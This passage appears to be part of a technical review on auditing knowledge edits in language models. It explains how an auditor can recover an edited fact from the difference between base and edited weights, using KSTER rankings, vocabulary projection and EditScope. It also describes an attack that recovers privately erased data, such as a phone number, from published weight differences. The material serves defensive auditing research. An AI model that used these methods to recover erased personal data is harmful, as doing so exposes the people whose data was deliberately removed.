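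Only the third test varied the estimate of C, and Sun and colleagues ran it on Llama-3 alone. There, 100 text samples were enough. Each sample is presumably a passage with many tokens, because if each gave only one key vector, every recovered row would lie in the span of those hundred keys, which would hardly include the keys of arbitrary subjects.

### What the guarantee assumes

Sun and colleagues prove that KSTER's first stage returns exactly the edited subjects under certain conditions. They state the theorem for MEMIT, but the argument for one edit is short. For each candidate, take the angle between its key and the line through the true key k. The score is the cosine of this angle, so the smallest angle wins. The theorem then needs the following:

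- The edited subject is on the candidate list.
- The key and the residual are not zero, so that Δ has rank one.
- C is invertible.
- The candidates are separable, which means that under the generic template, every wrong name's angle is larger than the right name's by at least some positive amount δθ.

Given these conditions, ΔC yields the line through k exactly, and the correct name's key makes the smallest angle with that line. The last condition nearly assumes the conclusion, but the proof also shows that the subtraction, the multiplication by C and the SVD lose nothing that matters for the ranking. Experiments are needed to determine whether the keys of real names are separable.

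The size of δθ determines how much error in C the auditor can afford. Suppose the estimate is C + E, where E is the error. The recovered row then points along

(C + E)C⁻¹k = k + EC⁻¹k

and makes an angle θ with k, where sin θ is at most ‖EC⁻¹k‖ / ‖k‖ as long as this ratio is below one. Replacing k with the recovered row changes each candidate's angle by no more than θ. In the worst case the right name moves away by θ and its closest rival moves nearer by θ, so the ranking is safe if θ is less than half of δθ. Sun and colleagues obtain the same condition for MEMIT, with a whole space of keys in place of k, and note that the error in C typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

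Liu and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.9 for the right subject and 0.04 for an unrelated one, which correspond to angles of 26 and 88 degrees. The recovered row could therefore be off by up to 31 degrees, half the gap between them, without changing which subject ranks higher. This large margin fits the finding that a rough estimate of C is good enough. But it is a margin between averages, and the auditor's difficulty is telling the right subject from the closest wrong name on the list.

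The datasets give each subject a fixed name, so Sun and colleagues' candidate lists always had the edited subject in exactly the editor's spelling, but an auditor's list may use a different name. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how far a key moves when the name changes. They had GPT-4o mini write ten rephrasings of each subject in 100 CounterFact records, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", and compared the keys in LLaMA-2. On a scale where the original name scores 1, rephrased names generally scored below 0.4, and some scored no higher than a random key.

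The figures from Yan and colleagues don't necessarily rule out matching by name, because they are scaled values of kᵀC⁻¹q, not the plain cosines that KSTER uses. They measure how much of an edit carries over from one name to the other. The inverse of C exaggerates small differences between keys, so plain cosines between aliases are probably higher. Liu and colleagues found this exaggeration when they measured how much an edited matrix's output shifts between a statement and an instruction. The shift was about 26.1 with C in the update formula and 17.4 with the identity matrix instead.

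An imperfect match with an alias also does little damage. If "Republic of Slovenia" ranks first for an edit to "Slovenia", the auditor has still found the right country. The auditor is misled only if an unrelated name ranks above the alias. Putting every known alias on the list would reduce this risk, and the IMDb test suggests that the extra entries would do little harm. This doesn't help when the subject is a description, as in the moon-landing edit.

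Subjects that share a last token could be hard to tell apart when the edit is in one of the earliest layers. The key comes from the subject's last token, which is "Jordan" for both "Michael Jordan" and "Barbara Jordan", assuming the model doesn't split the surname. The first name can influence the key only through attention, and in the earliest layers the key probably still reflects mainly the last token itself. Yan and colleagues found that shuffling the tokens of a name, which usually changes the last one, lowered their similarity measure about as much as rephrasing did.

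The ten million names of people in the IMDb test must include many that share a surname with an edited subject, yet recall hardly fell. The key must therefore depend on more than the last token by the first layer that MEMIT edits. The test covers only edited subjects who are people, and only that layer. Hase and colleagues showed that ROME can make a working edit at almost any layer, so an editor could choose a layer so early that names with the same ending collide.

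Two people with exactly the same name have the same key, so no method could tell them apart at this stage. The editor's algorithm didn't tell them apart either, because it works only on the text of the name.

Subjects with near-identical or related names, such as "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16", may well have much closer keys than unrelated subjects. For example, if the cosine between two such keys were 0.5, the right name, at about 0.9, would still match best. But the gap between the right and wrong names would shrink from 62 degrees to 34, and the tolerable error in the recovered row from 31 degrees to 17. At a late layer, where a subject's own key may have a cosine of only 0.5 across phrasings, the gap might disappear.

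Names can also overlap without looking alike. Yan and colleagues report this for "Michael Jordan" and "Kobe Bryant" after whitening (in the measure that includes C⁻¹). The overlap matters less for KSTER's ranking, which uses plain cosines, than for the edited model's outputs, because an edit to one player may also change what the model outputs about the other. The baseline that compares output probabilities could therefore confuse the two.

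An auditor should therefore check how high the best score is and how far it leads the next name, as well as which name ranks first. If the list contained "iPhone 16" but not the edited "iPhone 11", "iPhone 16" would probably rank first, with a score of about 0.5 if the same assumption holds. That is far above the score of a typical unrelated name, so it would look like a correct match to anyone who didn't know that the right name usually scores closer to 0.9.

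## Does the value direction reveal the new answer?

Splitting Δ gives the auditor the value direction u as well as the edited subject's key. Unlike the key, u has the same dimension as a hidden state, so multiplying it by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If "Rome" scores far above everything else, the auditor has the new answer without testing any candidates.

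There seems to be no published test that applies the output matrix to ROME's u and reports where the new object ranks. Related experiments suggest that u contains the new answer, but that the output matrix alone may not reveal it.

### Vocabulary projection

A transformer makes its prediction by normalising the final hidden state and multiplying it by an output matrix D, which has one row per token. Vocabulary projection applies this last step to a vector x from anywhere in the model:

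p(x) = softmax(D γ_f(x))

Here γ_f is the final normalisation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The reader then looks at the tokens with the highest probabilities.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, applying it to hidden states between layers and naming it the logit lens. Geva and others later used it on MLPs, where each column of W gives its own list of tokens and the matching entry of the key determines how much that column contributes. In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) extended the method to gradients, which training uses to adjust weights. They note that projections from later layers are easier to interpret than those from earlier ones.

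In the earlier two-dimensional example, the residual was r* = (3, −1). Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with output rows Rome = (1, 0) and Paris = (0, 1). Without normalisation, multiplying r* by these rows gives Rome a score of 3 and Paris a score of −1, so the edit pushes the model from Paris towards Rome.

The auditor starts with only the unit vector u, which is (0.95, −0.32) or its negative. With the right sign, Rome still ranks first, although its softmax probability drops from 98% to 78%. The ranking is therefore more informative than the probabilities, which depend on a length the auditor doesn't know. With the wrong sign, Paris ranks first, and the auditor would report the old answer as the new one.

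In a real model, the final normalisation removes most of the effect of length, but in GPT-2 and GPT-J it also adds a learned constant vector, which affects the token scores. When Katz and colleagues projected a vector of zeros in GPT-2 medium, the top tokens were a comma, "the" and "and". The auditor can cancel the constant by projecting both u and −u and subtracting one set of scores from the other. Llama 3's normalisation adds no constant, so flipping the sign of u reverses the ranking.

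### Reading both ends of the list

An auditor who doesn't know the sign of the value direction should check both the top and the bottom of the token ranking. In one of Katz and colleagues' examples, GPT-2 XL had to learn to complete "Pikachu is a type of" with "music" instead of "Pokémon". When they projected the gradient at the prompt's last token into the vocabulary, "Pokémon" was the most probable token in the upper layers and "music" was the least probable. The new answer ranked last because a gradient points towards higher loss, and training subtracts it.

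ROME adds r* to the output, so with the correct sign the new answer should be near the top of the ranking. If the auditor finds a plausible answer at each end, they can tell which is new by querying the base model, which still gives the old one.

These gradients are probably the best available substitute for ROME's u. ROME's optimiser starts from the old output and repeatedly moves it against the gradient of the loss at the subject's last token. At the first step, the penalty on "{subject} is a" has no effect because the predictions for that prompt haven't changed yet. That step therefore follows the reverse of the gradient that Katz and colleagues would project at this token, except that the optimiser rescales each entry. The residual is roughly the sum of up to 20 optimiser steps.

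Subtracting the old output interferes less with reading the new answer from the value direction than one might expect. The target contains most of the old output, so the subtraction leaves mainly what the optimiser added. Some of what remains may still suppress the old answer or other properties of the subject.

Katz and colleagues took 100 prompts and new answers from CounterFact and computed one gradient for each. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer consistently ranked among the least probable tokens in the gradient at the prompt's last token. This is the expected result, because a training step subtracts the gradient and so promotes those tokens. The gradients at other tokens generally showed the same pattern, but less clearly in the first few layers.

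ROME makes its change at the subject's last token, where the new answer is harder to identify in the published examples. For Pikachu, the least probable token there was "CDs" at layer 18, which Meng and colleagues chose for GPT-2 XL, and "Vinyl" at layer 20. An auditor might guess from these words that the answer was related to music. In the other example, the target answer to "Lionel Messi plays for" in GPT-2 Medium was "Paris". At layer 14, the gradient at the prompt's last token clearly gave "Paris", while the gradient at "Messi" gave only meaningless fragments such as "igmat". Two examples are too few to establish how often this happens.

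### Why the output matrix may not be enough

ROME's loss depends only on the whole model's predictions, so the target output doesn't have to score well when multiplied directly by the output matrix. The edit is usually in an early or middle layer, so many later layers can transform the vector before the model makes a prediction. Meng and colleagues hypothesise that attention in the upper layers copies the stored information from the subject's last token to the end of the prompt. If so, the residual has to be in a form that those attention layers can use, which may differ from the new object's row in the output matrix.

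Two experiments in *MicroLens* (2026) show how much the position matters. The first added a vector at the last token to change the model's answer to another country's capital. The logit lens direction for the new capital worked for 90% of 79 items from layer 7 onwards. The second used 100 pairs of countries and added a vector at the country's own token to replace one country with the other. The logit lens direction worked for only 2% and 16% of pairs in the middle layers compared, while a direction from a different projection method, the J-lens, succeeded. A vector that changes how the model represents a subject may thus have little in common with the vector that the output matrix associates with a word.

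These figures don't transfer directly to ROME, because swapping a country isn't the same as changing a fact about it. But a ROME edit, like the swap, acts on the subject's own token in an early or middle layer.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, come closest to testing projection on ROME edits. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and projected the hidden state at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary in every layer. The new object's probability rose gradually with depth, and it ranked above the old object in the earlier layers, even when the prompt included text designed to bring the old answer back. However, the hidden state combines the edit's contribution with everything else the model has computed about the subject so far, and a token can rank above the old answer without being near the top of the vocabulary. The gradual rise suggests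 that later layers make the new answer easier to read.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, used the logit lens to measure how much each layer's MLP contributes to an answer's score, averaged over 1,000 edits. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 4.55, compared with a baseline of 0.13. This is the best sign that projecting u might work in that model. In LLaMA-3.2 3B, the edited layer's contribution rose only modestly, and most of the new answer's score came from attention in layers 19 to 21.

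The LLaMA-3.2 result is somewhat doubtful. Holmov and colleagues report that the unedited model gave the original answers an average probability of about 0.00002, compared with 0.045 for the older and smaller GPT-2 XL, even though the newer model should know these facts at least as well. The researchers may have scored a form of the answer that LLaMA-3.2 rarely produces, such as the word without its leading space, which would also weaken the signal at the edited layer.

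Projection should easily reveal the new answer for some edits. Katz and colleagues built an editor that multiplies the output row of the new answer's token by the key at the prompt's last token and adds the product to W. The value direction is then the token's own output row, so projection should rank the new answer at or near the top. On CounterFact, this editor matched ROME on the edited prompt but generalised worse to paraphrases. An auditor who finds a rank-one difference whose value direction projects to one clear word may be looking at an edit that didn't come from ROME.

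The auditor can measure how well projection works before relying on it. After finding the edited layer, the auditor makes a few hundred practice edits at that layer of the base model, each with a known new object, and projects each u. The success rate for that model and layer is the share of edits whose new object ranks first, or among the first ten. At two seconds per edit, as for GPT-2 XL, 600 edits take about 20 minutes.

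Projection returns individual tokens rather than whole answers. For the moon-landing edit, the most we could expect is "Yuri" or the first piece of that name, and the auditor would have to work out the rest.

### EditScope

EditScope, the method of Youssef and colleagues, uses the model's own layers to read the edit instead of the output matrix alone. The training works like this:

1. Replace W in the model with one of many edited matrices.
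2. Feed the model five new tokens with random embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input). These tokens stay the same throughout and stand in for the missing prompt.
3. Compare the model's prediction with the new object of that edit, and adjust the weights of one layer to make this object more probable. The edited matrix itself stays fixed.
4. Continue with the other edited matrices, and stop when three rounds in a row bring no improvement on separate validation edits.

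Each training example uses the same input text but a different weight matrix, which reverses the usual setup.

Youssef and colleagues trained on 600 edited matrices, each containing one CounterFact edit, from 20 relations. They tested on another 300 edits from the same relations and on 330 edits from 11 relations not in the training set. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model output the new object, averaged over five runs.

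| Model | ROME, same relations | ROME, new relations | r-ROME, same relations | r-ROME, new relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 96.5 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 91.2 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

These results are for training the edited layer. Training a single earlier layer also worked well, but with later layers, accuracy fell as the trained layer got further from the edited one. Accuracy was slightly lower on a second dataset, built from the knowledge base YAGO. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to longer answers.

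The design also makes the results evidence about u itself. When the edited layer is the one being trained, training changes only weights that come before the edited matrix or operate beside it. The input is the same for every edit, so the same keys reach the edited matrix. For one of these keys, q, the edited matrix returns W q plus r* times the spillover factor. W q is identical for all edits, so only the r* term in the input to the later layers differs between edits. The model still outputs the right object in 91% to 99% of cases. The value direction therefore does reveal the new answer when the model's later layers decode it, even without the subject's name or the relation in the text.

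The same reasoning makes it unlikely that EditScope has memorised a list of answers. Many test answers probably also occur in the training set, because CounterFact uses a limited set of objects and the split is by relation. But the trained weights never receive the output of the edited matrix, so they can only set up a context in which the fixed later layers turn r* into a word. This context may still favour the kinds of answers common in CounterFact, such as cities and languages. The table doesn't show how well EditScope would do with an unusual answer.

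Since the later layers need only a multiple of r*, an auditor who holds Δ could simply run the base model on a neutral text and add u, scaled to a suitable length, to the edited layer's output. This would need no training, and the practice edits could show which text and which length of u work best. It falls between projection and EditScope, but there are no published results for it with ROME.

EditScope is also easier to use with the base checkpoint. An auditor who has it can make the training edits on the original model, as Youssef and colleagues did, whereas a defender without the original matrix would have to make them on top of the unknown edit. Storing 600 edited copies of GPT-J's matrix would take about 80 gigabytes at two bytes per number, but the auditor needs only one column and one row for each edit, about 25 megabytes in total. The training is specific to one model and, in these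 experiments, to one editing method.

### Overfitting to the new object

Youssef and colleagues attribute EditScope's accuracy mainly to overfitting, by which they mean that editing gives the new object an excessively high probability. ROME's settings make this likely, because its optimiser stops early only once the new object has a probability of about 0.95 or more after the editing prompt. In Holmov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 XL, the original answers had an average probability of 0.045 before editing, while the new answers averaged 0.87 after a ROME edit.

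*STEAM* (2025) reports that the probability of an edited answer under the logit lens rises sharply from the middle layers onwards, while it rises gradually for the reference facts.

Youssef and colleagues also tried EditScope on editors that change several matrices. For these editors, they trained the layer just before the edited ones and averaged the results over three runs. MEND trains a separate network to predict the weight change. AlphaEdit, a later method, restricts the change so that it has little effect on knowledge that should be preserved.

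| Editor | Model | Same relations | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT | Mistral (7B) | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 (8B) | 2.8 | 0.1 |

They suggest that better training settings might raise the Mistral figure. They explain the AlphaEdit result by saying that the method avoids overfitting, so the new object isn't as strongly present in the edited weights.

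That may not be the whole explanation. Xie and colleagues report that AlphaEdit edits to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 succeed in 100% of cases on the editing prompt, so the model can produce the new answer when the text mentions the right subject. EditScope uses a fixed input, and it can detect the residual only if that input's keys overlap with the key of each edit. AlphaEdit restricts its update so that ordinary keys produce almost no change in the output, and EditScope's fixed input probably produces fairly ordinary keys. The decoder would then receive almost no signal, however strongly the edit promotes the new object for its own subject.

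If this is right, adding the value direction to the model by hand should work better than EditScope on such edits, because it bypasses the key. But an AlphaEdit difference is harder to split than a ROME difference, because AlphaEdit changes several layers.

### What different edits have in common

EditScope can draw out hundreds of ROME edits with the same few keys only if their rows, which point along C⁻¹k, have something in common. Holmov and colleagues looked for common structure in another way, by training a mask of zeros and ones with the same shape as W. Multiplying the edited matrix by this mask entry by entry sets some weights to zero. They trained the mask to make the old object more probable than the new one, while removing at most about 10% of the weights and keeping the model's other predictions close to the original model's. The same mask had to work for 3,000 ROME edits from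 ten CounterFact relations.

On 1,700 edits not used in training, the mask made the model prefer the old object in 82% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 79% for LLaMA-3.2 and 68% for Qwen2.5. Without the mask, the edited models preferred it in less than 2% of cases. The Qwen2.5 mask removed 15% of the weights, more than the intended limit. On ten further relations, the success rate was 77% for GPT-2 XL and 59% for LLaMA-3.2. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while ROME made its edits, the share of successful edits fell from 98% to 38%.

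They conclude that ROME edits rely on a common set of weights, regardless of the fact being edited. They argue that a ROME edit produces such a strong signal that attention in later layers concentrates on it, and the original fact no longer reaches the output.

The GPT-2 XL mask concentrates on certain output entries. Most output entries keep over 90% of their weights, while entry 214 loses 75%. If the heavily masked entries serve to attract attention in every edit, part of u is the same for all edits and carries no information about the answer. An auditor could average the value directions of the practice edits, with their correct signs, and subtract this average from u before projecting it.

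But the mask results don't show that value directions look alike. Only 18% of the weights the mask removed were among those ROME had changed most, and in GPT-2 XL the average change at the masked positions was about a tenth of the average over the whole matrix. The mask may work partly by disabling weights that the edit depends on but barely alters. Computing the cosines between the value directions of the practice edits would show how similar they are.

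### Running the edited model instead

If the auditor has found the subject, they can find the new answer more directly by prompting the edited model. A prompt that combines the subject with the right relation should produce the new object, since ROME edits rarely fail on the prompt used to make them. The auditor doesn't know the relation yet, but can try a range of prompts and look for ones where the original and edited models disagree.

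The prompts should not mention the suspected old answer, because doing so can make the edited model return to it. Xie and colleagues put text about the old answer before the editing prompt, such as its Wikipedia summary or a question like "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?". ROME-edited versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct then gave the old answer in 38% to 62% of cases, depending on the kind of text. Typical edits would revert less often, because the study kept only facts for which such text had already brought back the old answer after an edit by at least one method. An auditor who asks the edited model whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris might still get a yes and wrongly conclude that nobody changed that fact.

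| Method | What the auditor needs | Evidence for single ROME edits |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting u | Output matrix; the sign of u, or a look at both ends of the list | No direct test; signs of success in GPT-2 XL, doubtful in Llama models |
| EditScope | Several hundred practice edits and a training run for each model | Names the new object in 87% to 100% of cases |
| Running the edited model | The subject and a prompt for the right relation | New object beats the old one in 99.9% of GPT-J edits |

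Projection and EditScope are most useful when the subject search fails, because neither needs a list of candidates. In the moon-landing case, if the value side had produced "Yuri", the auditor could have guessed that the edit concerned the history of spaceflight and tested descriptions as well as names. Youssef and colleagues also say that knowing the new object greatly narrows the search for the rest of the fact.

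## How are the relation and the old answer recovered and checked?

If the auditor finds that an edit concerns the Eiffel Tower and that the new answer is Rome, they can infer that the relation is almost certainly location. Other edits are more ambiguous. CounterFact has separate relations for a person's mother tongue and the language a person uses, so an edit that pairs the actress Danielle Darrieux with "English" could belong to either.

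The relation is the hardest part of the triple to recover because it leaves little trace in the weight difference. A subject's key hardly depends on the rest of the prompt, which makes the subject search work but also means that the row of Δ carries almost no information about the relation. The relation influences the column through the target output, but there it is mixed with the new object. ROME optimises a vector only to make the model give o' after the prompt, so two prompts about the same subject that call for the same kind of answer may well produce similar residuals.

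The auditor can look for the relation in the two models' behaviour, or train a classifier to find it in the weights. The behavioural method currently gives better results.

### Ranking prompts by the drop in entropy

KSTER's second stage starts from the recovered subject and a list of candidate prompt templates. It relies on the edited model being much more certain of its answer to the editing prompt than the base model was. The measure of uncertainty is the Shannon entropy of the model's prediction for the next token:

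H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t)

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and p(t) is the probability of that token. The entropy is zero when the model gives one token all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. For each template, the auditor fills in the subject, runs both models up to the point where the answer should come, and computes

score = (H before − H after) / (H after + ε)

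Here ε is 10⁻⁹ and only prevents division by zero. The auditor then ranks the templates from highest to lowest score. A list of 1,000 templates takes 2,000 short model runs.

Take a vocabulary of four tokens and three templates for the Eiffel Tower. The probabilities are invented.

| Template | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | H before | H after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "{} is located in the city of" | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.940 | 0.168 | 4.6 |
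| "{} was painted in" | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.280 | 1.168 | 0.1 |
| "{} is named after Gustave" | 0.985, 0.005, 0.005, 0.005 | the same | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0 |

The location template ranks first by a wide margin. The auditor should compare the two models because a rule that chose the most confident answer after the edit would pick the last template. That template has the lowest entropy after the edit, but the edit didn't affect it.

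Apart from ε, the score is the ratio of the two entropies minus one, so it doesn't depend on which token is most likely. If the base model had given Paris a probability of 0.97 and the edited model gave Rome 0.97, both entropies would be 0.168 and the score would be zero, even though the answer had changed. This matters for edits to famous facts, which the base model knows well. An auditor can guard against this by also computing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, which Sun and colleagues used only as a baseline for finding subjects.

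### How often the right prompt comes out on top

Sun and colleagues built a list of 1,000 templates, mostly from the first 2,000 entries of CounterFact and zsRE, so the list always included the exact template the editor used. For ROME, they did five single-edit runs for each combination of model and dataset. The table gives the share of runs in which the true template ranked first, in the top five or in the top 20.

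| Dataset and model | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| CounterFact, Llama-3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| zsRE, GPT-J | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| zsRE, Llama-3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| zsRE, Qwen2.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With five runs per row, a difference of 0.20 is a single edit, so the table can't show which model is easiest to audit. Across all 30 runs, the true template ranked first in 12 and in the top 20 in 27. The MEMIT tests, with 100 edits at once and 500 edits per combination, show a similar pattern. On CounterFact, top-1 recall was 0.47 to 0.51 and top-20 recall was 0.94 to 0.99. On zsRE, top-1 recall was 0.08 to 0.33 and top-20 recall was 0.55 to 0.83. Sun and colleagues attribute the lower zsRE figures to the more complex syntax of its question-and-answer prompts.

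The method is thus good at cutting 1,000 templates to 20 but poor at choosing among the 20. This is less of a problem for an auditor, who can read 20 pairs of answers in a few minutes. The recall figures also count only exact matches, so a paraphrase of the editor's template that ranks first counts as a miss, even though the auditor has found the relation.

A real auditor's list may lack the editor's template. Sun and colleagues tested longer lists but not incomplete ones. They added 9,000 templates written by the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro and repeated the MEMIT test. Top-20 recall on CounterFact fell by one or two points. They report a drop of at most 2% overall, but their zsRE figures show larger drops, from 0.76 to 0.72 for Llama-3 and from 0.63 to 0.52 for Qwen2.5.

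They also compared KSTER's score with the simpler rule of choosing the lowest entropy after the edit, again only for MEMIT with 100 edits. KSTER's top-1 recall was 13 to 16 points higher on CounterFact (for example, 0.51 against 0.35 for Llama-3) and 6 to 12 points higher on zsRE. Top-20 recall differed by at most four points in every comparison. The base model therefore mainly improves the order of the shortlist, and someone with only the edited model could draw up a shortlist nearly as good.

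### Why the true prompt sometimes ranks low

When Sun and colleagues plotted the true template's rank for edits to Llama-3 on CounterFact, the failures fell into two groups. In one, the template ranked between 6th and 100th, just behind templates with related meanings. In their example, the CounterFact record changes the place where the band Anaal Nathrakh was formed from Birmingham to Philadelphia, with the template "{}, that was created in {}". This template ranked 17th. The five highest-ranked templates were mostly about places too, including "The headquarters of {} is in {}" and "{} was developed in {}".

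Sun and colleagues attribute this to the edited model treating the band as something with a location, like a company, and not as a musical group. ROME and MEMIT make this confusion likely because the edited matrix adds the residual whenever it receives the subject's key, whatever the question. If the residual pushes towards Philadelphia, the model may become more certain of its answer to any question about the band that a city could answer. The competing templates are then not just noise in the ranking, because the edit did change the model's answers to them.

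In the other group, the true template ranked between 700th and 1,000th, close to the bottom. Here the edit raised the entropy, so the score was negative. Sun and colleagues call these "confused edits". They suggest the required change conflicts with the statistics in C, so the model's actual activations don't match the optimised target. The new object becomes more probable, but not by enough to dominate the prediction.

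This suggests a remedy that they didn't test. An auditor who has a guess at the new object, from the value direction or from EditScope, can rank the templates by how much the edit raises that object's probability. A confused edit would still score well, and so would the flip from a confident "Paris" to a confident "Rome". The ranking wouldn't help with Anaal Nathrakh, since the edit presumably made Philadelphia more probable after all the place templates.

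### Predicting the relation from the weights

Youssef and colleagues tested whether the relation can be read from the edited matrix without running the model. They made ROME edits from several CounterFact relations and compressed each edited matrix to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the matrices vary most. They then trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to predict the relation, using 50 edits per relation for training and 50 for testing. They repeated each experiment five times with randomly chosen relations. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

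| Number of relations | Chance | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6 | 99.4 | 96.0 | 92.4 |
| 5 | 19.6 | 90.3 | 92.2 | 78.6 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 56.7 |
| 30 | 3.6 | 64.9 | 57.2 | 26.6 |

Even with 30 relations, accuracy is 7 to 18 times chance, so the weights do carry information related to the relation. But the classifier may be recognising the kind of subject or the kind of answer rather than the relation itself. For example, five of the CounterFact relations have languages as answers, and a classifier that detected only "a person and a language" would do well until two such relations appeared in the same test. The results on a second dataset fit this explanation. Youssef and colleagues chose 15 relations from the knowledge base YAGO to be more diverse, and accuracy on these was 92% for GPT-2 XL, 84% for GPT-J and 74% for Llama 3, compared with 76%,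 73% and 44% on 15 CounterFact relations.

Having the base checkpoint may not improve this classifier much by itself. All the edited matrices in the experiment came from the same base, and PCA normally starts by subtracting the average of its examples. That cancels the base weights, so the classifier was probably already working on the differences. Splitting each difference and training on the value direction alone would be more promising, because the row mostly describes the subject. At two seconds per edit, as for GPT-2 XL, generating training data with 50 edits for each of 30 relations would take 50 minutes.

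For a model like Llama 3, the classifier is right about a quarter of the time, so it can't identify the relation on its own. It could still break ties in KSTER's shortlist. Youssef and colleagues advise concentrating on the relations an attacker seems likely to target, because accuracy is much higher when there are few to tell apart.

### Asking the base model for the old answer

Once the auditor has the subject and the prompt, they can combine them and run the base model on the result. Its continuation should be the old answer.

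The success rate of the full procedure depends on every step. Sun and colleagues measured it for MEMIT with 100 edits by recovering the subjects, ranking the prompts and querying the base model. The table gives the share of old answers they recovered using the best 1, 5 or 20 prompts for each subject.

| Dataset and model | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
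| CounterFact, Llama-3 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| zsRE, GPT-J | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| zsRE, Llama-3 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| zsRE, Qwen2.5 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

There is no matching table for ROME. On CounterFact, the top-1 figures are about 15 points below the rate at which the true prompt ranked first, so having the right prompt isn't always enough. This is probably because base models often continue a prompt with something other than the fact. In examples from Youssef and colleagues, GPT-2 XL completes "Concha Espina passed away at" with "the age of 84 on", although the edited answer was Melbourne, and "Last Comic Standing was released on" with "DVD in the US on", although the answer in CounterFact is a television network.

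An auditor who knows the new answer can repair this by hand. If the edited model gives a city, the auditor can give the base model a prompt that only a city can complete, such as "The city where Concha Espina died is". Generating several tokens and looking at the most probable alternatives also helps.

Sometimes the wrong prompt gives the right old answer. For Qwen2.5 on zsRE, the true prompt ranked first for only 8% of edits, yet the top-ranked prompt produced the old answer for 25%. A related question can have the same answer, as when somebody's mother tongue is also the language they write in. In the Anaal Nathrakh case, however, an auditor who chose the headquarters template would ask the base model where the band has its headquarters, and the model might output a different city from the one the editor replaced.

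A defender without the base checkpoint has to recover the old answer from the edited model. Deleting only the leading SVD component of the edited matrix restored few of Llama 3's original outputs, but Youssef and colleagues restored more by deleting up to 15 components. At the best setting for each model, the next token matched the original model's for about 94% of edits to GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. They chose these settings using the same 310 edits on which they report results, so the figures are slightly inflated. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) leaves the edited weights unchanged and instead trains a prefix for factual prompts that makes the model return the original object. Both methods need a prompt about the edited fact to recover the old answer, so they don't replace the search for the subject and relation.

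### Edits that were meant to erase a fact

The privacy attack of Sun and colleagues works because this last step is easy. When a company edits a person's phone number out of an open model and publishes the corrected weights, copies of the old version remain in circulation. An attacker with both versions can take the difference between their weights, recover the name and the prompt, and use them to get the number from the old model. With only the old version, the attacker would have to guess whose data it contained.

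The experiments used public facts from CounterFact and zsRE, not private data, and the attack's first guess at the old answer was right about a third of the time at best. A real attacker who suspects a privacy edit might do better by using only templates about things such as phone numbers and addresses, which removes most of the competing prompts. But the method depends on the edit making the model more certain. If the company trained the model to give a vague or varied reply, the entropy could rise and the true prompt would fall to the bottom of the list, where an attacker might not think to look.

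An attacker doesn't always need the old version of the model either. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Patil and others that detected erased answers in the intermediate layers of edited models. That attack needed the original prompt, which a weight difference supplies.

If the company finds the leak before release, it can avoid the problem by publishing only the edited version. After release, nobody can recall the old file. Sun and colleagues propose that policymakers and hosting platforms make "edit auditability" a standard requirement. This would help auditors of tampered models, but it would also make privacy edits easier to reverse.

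### Checking a recovered fact

The auditor now has a proposed triple with an old and a new object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris → Rome). Each part came from a ranking, which always has a top entry, even when that entry is wrong.

The simplest check is to ask both models about the fact in several different ways. The base model should keep answering Paris and the edited one Rome. These questions, too, should leave out the old answer. One failed paraphrase doesn't refute the finding. For the detection experiments described below, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues used ROME to make 1,000 separate CounterFact edits to GPT-J and 1,000 to GPT-2 XL. After a paraphrased prompt, the new object was the most probable next token for 837 of the GPT-J edits and 722 of the GPT-2 XL edits, so a test that used one paraphrase would fail for about 16% and 28% of them.

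Behaviour alone can't separate the editor's prompt from its close competitors. For that, the auditor can repeat the edit: run ROME on the base model with the recovered subject, prompt and new object, at the same layer, and compare the new difference Δ' with the published Δ. Both are rank-one matrices, Δ = g u wᵀ and Δ' = g' u' w'ᵀ, so the cosine between them, treating each matrix as one long vector, is simply

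cos(Δ, Δ') = (u · u')(w · w')

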